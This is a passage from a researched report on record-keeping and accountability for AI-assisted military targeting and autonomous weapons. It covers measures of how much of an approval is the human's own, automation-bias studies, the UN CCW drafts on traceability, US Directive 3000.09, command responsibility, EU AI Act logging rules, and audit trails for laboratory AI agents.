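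The manufacturer who made that statement has an interest in making his drones sound effective, and no flight record is public. If the statement is accurate, the launch is easier to attribute, because someone chose the area expecting the drones to kill everyone in it, much as an artillery officer chooses where shells will fall. Which drone killed which soldier matters little to that person's responsibility if the area contained only enemy soldiers, but it would matter a great deal if some of them had been surrendering, because the launcher could not have seen them do so.

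In the second case, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Zaporizhzhia region in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercial Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, since the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. But by his account the drone did not select the victims either. It crashed on its way to something else, as a badly steered missile might. The operators decided to send an experimental weapon to attack a petrol station near civilians, and an inquiry can judge that decision without knowing what the software calculated in its last seconds.

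Suppose Corporal Reyes, from the drone team in the earlier sections, launches a drone of this kind. A log made before take-off could contain:

- the area, time limit and category of target, and who chose each;
- the software version, its test results and who approved it for use;
- the latest information about civilians in the area, and who had seen it;
- the order to launch, and Reyes's own action.

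These entries would help investigators judge whether Major Haddad had authorised the launch, whether the area was reasonable and whether Reyes knew of a shelter next to the tanks. They would not show that Reyes selected the object the drone hit. If Reyes followed a valid order and nobody had told him about the shelter, investigators using the log would turn to Haddad and whoever prepared the information.

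The later part of the flight is harder to reconstruct. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that when jamming cuts a drone's radio link, nobody can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike. This is often true, because jamming can stop the drone from sending its record home and the explosion may destroy any copy on board. But a recorder could survive the explosion, a second drone could film the attack, and the Zaporizhzhia wreckage yielded useful evidence. Investigators would still need to reach the wreck, which may lie behind enemy lines.

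The gap affects criminal cases most. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that prosecutors need proof of intent in a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to face charges when a drone that nobody can observe kills in a way nobody could foresee. He wants a treaty, which governments were about to discuss in Geneva, and wants it to make companies liable too. A record of the launch can weaken the commander's defence if it shows that a warning had made the danger foreseeable. If nobody tested the drone or looked for civilians, the record cannot show this, and the commander can be punished only if the law also covers the failure to check.

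### Speed and secrecy

Armies want AI largely because it is fast. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that General Sir Roly Walker, head of the British Army, said its Asgard system had cut the digital targeting process from hours or days to seconds or minutes. If approving an attack takes too long, the target, such as a rocket launcher, may move, soldiers under fire may die waiting, or an enemy with fewer checks may shoot first.

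This may be a reason to shorten deliberation, but it hardly justifies keeping fewer records, since a computer can save the recommendation, the screen and the time of approval without delaying anyone. People take longer to make a record. The Cove describes a commander who has 90 seconds, 30 of them for the legal officer, to decide on a recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94 from an ally's software. The commander has never met the people who spent 16 hours gathering the intelligence, and has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies.

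The article proposes that the operator read out the recommendation, its score, the model's name and any warning about the data, and that the commander repeat each one before authorising the strike. This would probably take about ten seconds, and any voice recording would capture it. The Vincennes inquiry had no voice recording of the ship's internal circuits. Such a recording would show that the commander had heard the warning, but only experiments can show how far the approval is the commander's own judgment.

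A stronger justification for secrecy is that full targeting records could expose informants and the reach of sensors. They could also help an enemy deceive the software, since decoys already hinder Maven. Drone Wars UK reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence refuses to give details of three air force AI programmes, Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon.

People with security clearance could still review AI-recommended strikes. The Cove's article proposes keeping a file on each such strike, naming the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about its training data. A named authority would convene the review, and higher headquarters would look for patterns across many files. A second officer would have to approve strikes above a set level of risk. The files could stay classified, and the procedure could be published at a suitable level.

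The proposal's weakness is that the reviewers belong to the army they are reviewing. In the Minab case, the Pentagon controls both the findings and their release. A better arrangement would give a court, an inspector or a committee of legislators a legal right to read the files by a fixed date. The system could also send that body a hash of each day's log, so that it could detect later changes without seeing the targets.

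Some facts can also be made public. The United States published its Vincennes inquiry, with parts blacked out, in 1988, the year of the shootdown, and it released more than 1,000 civilian-harm assessments to the New York Times in 2022. Moore had already told reporters that AI helped to find targets in the February 2024 strikes, so telling al-Rawi's family whether it had helped to find this one would have given an enemy little. CENTCOM said that it did not know, rather than refusing to answer on grounds of secrecy.

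## Experiments on how much of an approval is the human's own

Major Haddad's name beside an approval shows that she had the authority to give it, but not whether the decision would have been different if the software had acted alone. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to measure that difference over a long run of decisions. Other researchers have tested how readily people give up a correct judgement when a machine disagrees.

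### Measuring the human's share

The measure uses entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Z is the final decision, and Y is everything the machine contributes, including its data, its analysis and its recommendation. The human's share is the part of the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y:

share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Suppose the software recommends approval for half of all requests and refusal for the other half, and Haddad follows each kind of recommendation 98% of the time. She then approves half of the requests, so H(Z) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

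−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

Haddad's share is therefore about 14%. If she followed the software 90% of the time, her share would be 47%.

The share measures how far Haddad's decisions vary independently of the machine, not how good they are. If she ignored the software and decided by tossing a coin, her share would be 100%. The share also counts agreement as dependence. If she studies every video before she sees the recommendation and reaches the same answer as the software in 98 cases out of 100, her share is still 14%, although she would have made the same decisions without the software.

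The result also depends on which cases the log includes. Suppose the software scans 1,000 vehicles and forwards 20 as targets, and Haddad approves 19 of them. In a log of the 20 requests, the software always recommends approval, so knowing its recommendation removes no uncertainty about her decision, and her share is 100%. In a log of all 1,000 vehicles, her share is about 4%, and an army could truthfully publish either figure.

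Douer and Meyer assume that conditions stay stable while the log accumulates. If Haddad gradually learns to trust the software, the year's average may not describe any single month. Their model also leaves out time. It can give the same share to an officer who must approve each strike and to one who can only stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead, even if the second officer has just ten seconds to react.

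### When a low share is proper

Suppose the software makes two errors in every hundred recommendations, one of each kind, and Haddad overrides only those two. All her decisions are then correct, and her share is 14%. An officer who accepts those two and overrides two correct recommendations has the same share but makes four errors.

To calculate the best share, Douer and Meyer assume that the officer is rational and knows how reliable the machine is. They also assume that, for a given kind of object, her observations are independent of the machine's, and at first that she and the designers agree on how bad each kind of error is. They measure ability by sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and for other objects. When the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the officer's, her best share falls below 20%.

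The officer's best share can be higher if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Software designed to miss as few targets as possible will flag many farm trucks. An officer who cares more about sparing farmers should follow it less, even if it tells farm trucks from targets better than she does.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They are right that the demand guarantees little, but an officer with a low share can still be useful, because the measure gives no extra weight to important decisions. A refusal that saves a school counts no more than one that spares an empty truck.

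An inquiry can learn more by comparing the actual share with the best share. If both are 5%, the designers left the officer little to add. If the best share is 40% and the actual share is 5%, she probably relied on the software too much, perhaps because she had too many requests to check.

### Tests with students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students in Tel Aviv to play factory inspectors. Rectangles on a screen represented products, and the defective ones tended to be longer. A red or green light showed whether the machine had classified the product as defective. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product and two for accepting a defective one.

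Half the students had a hard version of the task, in which the lengths of good and defective products overlapped more. Every student worked with an accurate machine that was right 87% of the time and a poor one that was right 69% of the time. They completed 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly for practice. In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two machines of equal sensitivity. One flagged almost every defective product, but also 65% of the good ones.

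| Task | Machine | Best share | Actual share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard, second experiment | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard, second experiment | Many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The largest gaps appeared when students with the hard task had an accurate machine. They overestimated their own ability and contributed more than three times the best share. Their decisions had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the machine alone, so they would have done better by always following the machine's light.

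The gap between actual and felt responsibility was much smaller. Across the six conditions, the two correlated at 0.94, and Douer and Meyer infer that students judged their contribution quite accurately. The students did know when they were contributing more, but the test cannot show whether they felt too responsible overall, because a rating of 2.5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular percentage and the researchers rescaled both sets of figures before comparing them.

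The students' feelings also depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had actually contributed. If officers are similar, Haddad's testimony that she used her own judgement may partly reflect a low opinion of the software. The students learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas Haddad may never find out.

### Judging a single approval

The share is an average over many decisions, but an inquiry usually concerns one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore offers two other measures for a single event.

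In their example, one object in five is a target. The machine flags an object, which raises the probability that it is a target to 72%. The person's own observation alone would put the probability at 1%. A rational person who combined the two would estimate 8%. The first measure compares this estimate's distance from each of the other two, which puts the human's share of the contribution at 79%.

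The person rejects the object, which turns out to be a target. The second measure compares the expected value of the available choices and rates the rejection as fully reasonable despite the bad result, because the evidence at the time left only an 8% chance that the object was a target.

Both measures are based on what an ideal person would have concluded, so they don't show what the officer thought. The second also depends on the scale the analyst uses to value the outcomes. In the example, dividing every value by 100 raises the score for acceptance from almost 0 to about 85%, even though rejection is still the better choice. Using this measure for a real strike would also require someone to assign a number to a farmer's life.

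### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

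People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. People with perfect practice scores switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice aircraft wrong.

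Switching does not by itself show bias, because people also switch when they accept good advice and correct a mistake. The participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts only the cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

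Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to that. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

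Cadets also switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army therefore needs to be sure its software is well tested before telling officers so.

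Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public, who had taken the survey three years earlier. Neither group had a commander waiting or lives at stake.

The cadets also reportedly rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public. This figure is probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four out of nine rounds, there should be about 524 trials, which is close to the paper's count of 516. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

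### Experts, effort and confidence

Studies of untrained volunteers may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with little reason to check the advice. The few studies that did find bias in experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

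Even motivated people may let errors through if correcting them is inconvenient. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. If Haddad can approve with one click but must fill in a form to refuse, the form may cause some approvals.

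People who do check can still miss the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who supervised an AI agent writing software. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which used eye tracking and planted defects, therefore separately measures three things that an ordinary approval log doesn't contain: how thorough people think they were, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect.

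### What to add to the log

The most useful addition would be the officer's own judgement, recorded before she sees the recommendation. Suppose two officers each follow the software in 98 cases out of 100, but the first changed her initial answer to match it once and the second did so 38 times. The initial answers show that only the second often deferred to the software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that asking for a judgement first also reduces over-reliance. For the drone team, the first screen would have to show Haddad the video without the software's label, since the label is itself a recommendation.

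*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists this and several other indicators of effective review. Together with records of the evidence and reasons, they suggest the following fields:

| Field | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Whether the recommendation changed the officer's mind | She may enter a careless guess, knowing that she can revise it |
| Viewing time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have examined the evidence | An expert may need only seconds, and an unattended screen can stay open for minutes |
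| Evidence opened | Whether she looked beyond the label and score | She may open every file out of habit |
| Rejection rate and the software's error rate | Whether errors are getting through | She may reject the wrong requests |
| Planted errors caught | Whether her checks work | She may be more careful if she expects a test |
| Reasons | What she says she relied on | She may paste the same sentence each time |

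A rejection rate means little without the software's error rate. If 5% of the software's recommendations are wrong and Haddad overrides 2%, at least 3% are wrong and still go through. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high rejection rate does not prove good oversight either. Reviewers therefore also need to examine individual cases.

Reviewers should give reasons for approvals as well as refusals. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared with AI agents, specifies a record when a reviewer changes an agent's output, including the reviewer's name, the changes and the rationale. If only changes need a rationale, accepting the output is less work than changing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements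 for rubber-stamping.

Planted errors test the officer's checks most directly, but a false target in a live queue could lead to a real strike. An army should plant such errors only in exercises or with the weapon physically locked.

Officers can game most of these fields. If commanders expect them to refuse 5% of requests, an officer can refuse one in twenty at random. She will look more independent, but her decisions will be worse. It is therefore better not to set targets like this, even if the army records the refusal rate.

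Viewing time is better at ruling out a proper review than at proving one. Nobody can watch a 30-second video in two seconds, but someone who spends two minutes on the screen may daydream for a minute and a half of it. A reliable record of viewing time would still help with disputes such as the one over approval times in Gaza, where Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect.

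The strongest objection to logging every glance and pause is its effect on staff. Such a log is intrusive, and superiors could use it to punish slow officers, who would then hurry. It could also make an officer a moral crumple zone if it recorded her lapses in detail but not the decisions that caused them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, warns that overloaded reviewers start to approve requests as a formality. The log should therefore include the length of the queue, the time allowed for each request and the name of whoever set that time. The army could keep individual viewing records sealed until an inquiry needs them and use unit averages for routine checks, though an average can hide one officer who approves everything unread.

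## What laws and directives require to be recorded

No treaty requires armed forces to record who approved an attack by an autonomous weapon. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, experts from its member states drafted elements of a possible new agreement and argued over whether it should require the weapons to be "traceable".

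### "Traceable" in the UN drafts

An early draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The version of 18 December 2025 no longer contained this wording (GGE on LAWS, 2025). *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation the next month complained that the language on traceability was missing. Human Rights Watch asked for it to be restored, arguing that human control would not be meaningful without it.

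The reference to traceability was back in the draft of 7 July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross supports keeping the reference and links traceability to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. On that view, traceability helps to keep a weapon under control as well as to assign blame. Human Rights Watch also urged the experts to keep the reference in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to their last session on 1 September.

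Delegates debated the term "traceable" that week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico and Peru supported it, Mexico because it would give accountability a foundation. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" before the disputed terms. The United Kingdom objected that "traceable", in technical usage, means being able to reconstruct a system's development, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and generally does not refer to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The UK suggested referring only to explainability, though it would accept "traceable" if the text linked it to explainability.

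The UK has a point about the usage, and the early draft was ambiguous. "Traceable to those responsible" could mean that commanders can follow what the weapon did, or that an inquiry can trace a strike back to the commanders. A log of software versions, sensor data and scores, without names, would satisfy only the first reading. But explainability can't replace traceability on either reading. Software could show Major Haddad a clear reason for every label and delete it a minute later, leaving investigators no record of those reasons.

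The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that he had kept the disputed terms in his draft of 3 September and added an explanation of what they required, according to another United Nations transcript. A later UN transcript confirms that the experts adopted their final report by consensus at the end of the week. It was the fifth version since December listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026).

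### Accountability without a log

The December draft already had a section on accountability, which begins from the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Under the draft, states must ensure that individuals are accountable, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should provide understandable screens, instructions and training. They must also have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict.

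None of these provisions requires a weapon to record anything. If a soldier launched an autonomous drone that saved no data and the drone hit a clinic, the army could comply with them by interviewing the soldier and writing a report.

The September debate weakened the duty to investigate. Peru was willing to drop the word "internal", which would have left more room for outside investigators, while Mozambique wanted each state to decide how to carry out the duty. Then In den Bosch cut the paragraph to what he called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record before the adoption that "must" in the text only restated duties each state already had.

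Another part of the draft may be more useful to investigators. Under it, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon may carry out by itself, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. If an army recorded these limits at launch, investigators could check the flight against them. This would help with drones like those that Ukraine and Russia have launched to find their own targets.

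The text covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. In den Bosch explained that coverage depends on what a system can do, so a drone that could attack by itself would be covered even if its crew chose every target. The software used in Gaza and Minab would probably not be covered, because it recommended targets for people to approve and did not fire anything.

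### Two more years of talks

The CCW's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the experts' text. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents were enough to block the mandate. Jurist reported that the conference instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument and postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework.

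In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. By the conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

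Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Türkiye, which also opposes a treaty, said that nothing in the experts' report should oblige states to share source code or training data. An inquiry into a faulty weapon might need them, though a government investigating its own weapon could obtain them without showing them to other countries.

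Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The ICRC wants a treaty to go beyond present law by banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example for the second rule is a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control of the weapon.

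Russia is right that existing law applies, and that law already requires investigation of possible war crimes. But it doesn't specify what data a weapon must save for investigators, and neither would a treaty based on the present drafts. A voluntary technical standard could specify this, and governments might agree on one sooner than on a treaty, but the armies with the most to hide could ignore it.

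### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Deveraux (2026) still treats the 2023 version as current policy in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph published by the US Army War College in January 2026.

The directive requires designers to choose technology and data that "relevant personnel" can inspect, audit and explain. It doesn't define this term, which could include the department's inspector general but gives no right of access to a court, a foreign government or a victim's family.

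The directive also contains a principle called "traceable", which requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its makers developed it, and requires data sources and documentation to be auditable. This is close to the British reading of the word. The principle would help an inquiry find out why software misclassified irrigation pipes as weapons, but not who approved the strike.

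The directive is much more specific about who approves the weapon itself. Before formal development, the weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces may use it, it needs a second approval, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. If the algorithms or intended targets later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. An inquiry would therefore need the software version from the log to check whether the approval still covered the weapon that fired.

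Many weapons do not need this approval. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt, and these would include the drone team's. Some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks are also exempt. Officials must document their finding that a weapon is exempt. The deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

After a weapon enters service, the department must keep collecting data on its performance to detect faults and unsafe changes, following standards set by its director of operational testing. The directive specifies which officials approve a weapon, but it does not require a log of each engagement or a record of who used the weapon, and it sets no retention period. Other US regulations may include these requirements.

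The directive also applies only to weapon systems, a term defined in another document, so it is debatable whether the directive covers headquarters software such as Maven.

### Deveraux's proposal for commanders

Deveraux counts the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in the directive and complains that commanders can't learn from it what they must do before using an autonomous weapon. He argues that a human is always in control of such a weapon, because people design it, give it a mission and decide when and where to launch it. Policy should therefore regulate those earlier decisions instead of the last seconds before a strike. His proposal has four parts:

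- Certification: operators would have to pass a course, including simulated missions, and would then hold a formal qualification.
- Authority: a division or joint task force would control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while brigades or even battalions could release less controversial ones.
- Restrictions: before each mission, staff would complete a checklist covering the flight path, the attack area, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.
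- Accountability: units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks, and a central database would collect the cases, as one does for aviation accidents.

Most of these would produce entries that a role-based log could use. Certification would become a condition for holding the operator role, and an inquiry could check whether the army had met it on the day. The checklist would record the permitted targets and, if signed, who had chosen them. Deveraux also suggests a report after every mission with such a weapon, which would document the successful missions too and so make it possible to calculate the rate of wrongful strikes.

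The proposal is weaker on what counts as human judgement. Deveraux considers a lawful planning process by certified staff sufficient. In one of his scenarios, autonomous weapons identify enemy command posts by searching for tents with strong radio emissions. A field hospital can also have tents and radios. Suppose Haddad's staff enter that description, complete every checklist item and launch, and the weapon finds the hospital four hours later. The record would show full compliance. It would reveal the mistake only if the checklist also required staff to record whether and where anyone had looked for hospitals in the area.

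Deveraux doubts that engineers will always be able to make these weapons explain themselves, and he expects policy to shift towards audits after the event. This makes good records more important, but he doesn't specify what a weapon should save or for how long. In US military aviation, safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality because they aim to prevent the next crash, and a separate investigation deals with blame. Using a single database for both investigations would give crews a reason to report less.

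### What a commander knew

A log can also be evidence against people who took no part in a strike. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty of crimes their subordinates commit. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies this to commanders who knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

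The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a narrower test in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat general in the Bosnian war, where its appeal judges rejected negligence as a basis for guilt. The commander must have had information actually available that put him on notice of offences (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*).

Suppose Sergeant Lind deliberately labels farmers' trucks as armed pickups so that Haddad, who is also his commander, will approve strikes on them. On 3 March a colleague sends Haddad a complaint about two such cases, and on 12 March Lind does it again. If the log shows that Haddad opened the complaint on 4 March, that is strong evidence that she knew. If it shows only that the complaint reached her account, she may still have had reason to know, because the information was available to her. If the colleague had instead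 sent the complaint to the wrong office, Haddad would probably have had no notice under the Yugoslav test. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors could still argue that she should have known, for example because Lind's labels had been wrong far more often than anyone else's.

The time of each entry is as important as its content. When a complaint reached Haddad on 14 March, two days after the strike, she had to act on it or pass it to the authorities, so the log should also record what she did next. The complaint can't be used to show that she failed to prevent the strike.

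A test based on notice gives commanders an incentive to avoid bad news, since they are safer if it doesn't reach them. In the reported account of the Minab strike, an analyst's note that the site had changed never reached the commanders. An army can reduce this incentive by sending warnings to commanders automatically and recording any attempt to switch the warnings off.

The doctrine works less well when the machine makes the mistake. If engineers had warned Haddad that the software confused pipes with weapons, she would have known about a danger but not about a crime, because software cannot form criminal intent. Malik and colleagues conclude that knowing what a system could do would not have met the Blaškić test. They add that a fast autonomous system may give no warning before it causes harm. The lack of warning seriously limits the doctrine for a first strike, but less so for a tenth,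 because by then someone should have received damage assessments from the previous nine.

A claim against the state is simpler because, as Malik and colleagues point out, the conduct of a state's own armed forces is attributable to the state, whoever or whatever carried it out. The farmer's country would have to prove that the strike was unlawful and that this army carried it out, but would not have to name Haddad.

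### The EU AI Act

The clearest legal duty to name the people behind a machine-assisted decision is in a civilian law, the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in hiring, education and policing. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that companies and authorities can detect risks and monitor how the systems work. For most of these systems, the log doesn't have to identify the person who acted on the output, so a log of software that ranks job applicants could lawfully omit the recruiter's name.

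Remote biometric identification has stricter rules. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a railway station with a watchlist. Article 12 requires their logs to include at least:

- when each use began and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input that produced a match, such as the image of a face;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

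Article 14 generally requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to verify and confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This resembles separation of duty, except that both people perform the same step. The rule protects against one careless officer, but a poor photograph could still mislead both.

The second check isn't required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is large because authorities are most likely to use such systems in those fields. Article 12 doesn't repeat the exception, so the log should still identify whoever verified the match, but it may contain one name instead of two.

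The required entries also omit much of what investigators would want to know. Two names do not show whether the second officer saw the first one's answer, how long either of them looked, or whether they disagreed at first. The log must keep the input for a search that found a match but not for one that found nothing, so if the system wrongly fails to recognise someone, the log may contain no image of that person.

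Providers and users must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months is short for an inquiry, and if the same minimum applied to the drone team, the army could delete the record of Haddad's 12 March approval in mid-September. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market. An investigator who arrived in the second year might therefore find a full description of the software but no record of who had used it.

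The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The naming rule is therefore not yet binding.

It will not bind armed forces even then, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If police search a crowd with face recognition software, the Act will require a record of who confirmed the match, but it will not require one if an army uses the same software only to select people for attack. These purposes are excluded because defence and national security remain the responsibility of the member states, any of which could adopt a similar record-keeping rule for its own forces.

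### Who may read the record

The four texts differ most in whom they identify and who can inspect the result.

| Text | Who is named | What is logged | How long it is kept | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 | No individual; a responsible chain of command must exist | Nothing specified; states must investigate and report incidents | No period | The state's own investigators |
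| Directive 3000.09 | The offices that approve a weapon | Design documents, test results and performance data | No period | "Relevant personnel" |
| Deveraux's proposal | Certified operators and the commander with release authority | Mission checklists, mission reports and unintended attacks | No period | Army investigators and those who develop, teach or use the weapons |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | The people who verified a match | Time of use, database and matching input | At least six months | Authorities, on a reasoned request |

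Only the AI Act gives a body outside the organisation a right to see the logs. The equivalent for military records could be a committee of legislators with security clearance. Malik and colleagues propose that a government be required to notify such a committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. In the notice, the government would confirm that it had identified the responsible unit and commander and had assessed proportionality, and would describe the targets and foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the officials who had carried out the review, because it is harder to keep false answers consistent than to write a false notice.

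In a comparison of oversight committees in the UK, the US, India, Germany, France and Australia, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that let a committee read secret material often bar it from examining particular ongoing operations. Governments would have to change those laws first, but none would need a treaty to do so.

The 72-hour rule applies to the decision to deploy a weapon, not to each attack with it. This is practical, since the committee could not read thousands of strike files. For the drone team, the rule would require a notice when the army first authorised the recognition software for use against vehicles. To review request 118, the committee would also need the right to ask for that file later, and a retention period long enough that the file still exists.

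## AI agents in laboratories and organisations: records of delegated work

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools, often for hours at a time. Its messages and commands are text, so software can save all of them. In November 2026, two research groups published accounts of agents that ran experiments on real laboratory instruments. The groups also reported what the records showed about who had decided what.

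### VISION-CC: from an idea to a result

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes VISION-CC, a team of AI agents that ran X-ray experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist gave the aims in ordinary language, and an agent called the Team Lead turned them into tasks for four specialist agents. The Operator ran the instrument, the Analyst processed the data, a steering agent chose where to measure next, and the Writer drew live maps of the results. The team mapped films of tiny crystals in three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours.

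The system kept every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents. Afterwards, an auditing program used a language model to reconstruct the decisions in four steps:

- It searches the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections, and credits each to whoever made it first.
- It links each decision to the ideas it takes up and the evidence it relies on.
- It links decisions to the changes in computer code that carried them out. The transcripts contain the old and new text of each edit, with its time and author.
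- It links those edits to later findings, looking for shared content or for findings within 20 minutes of an edit.

Three separate checks by the model assess each link, and at least two must accept it. In the second session, this produced the following chain:

| Step | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Scientist | Noticed that measurement 460 seemed to have an extra peak |
| Decision | Team Lead | Agreed, and gave the Analyst the task of examining it |
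| Code | Analyst | Wrote a script that missed the peak, looked at a plot, and wrote a better one |
| Result | Analyst | Confirmed the peak, which the team then used to steer later measurements |

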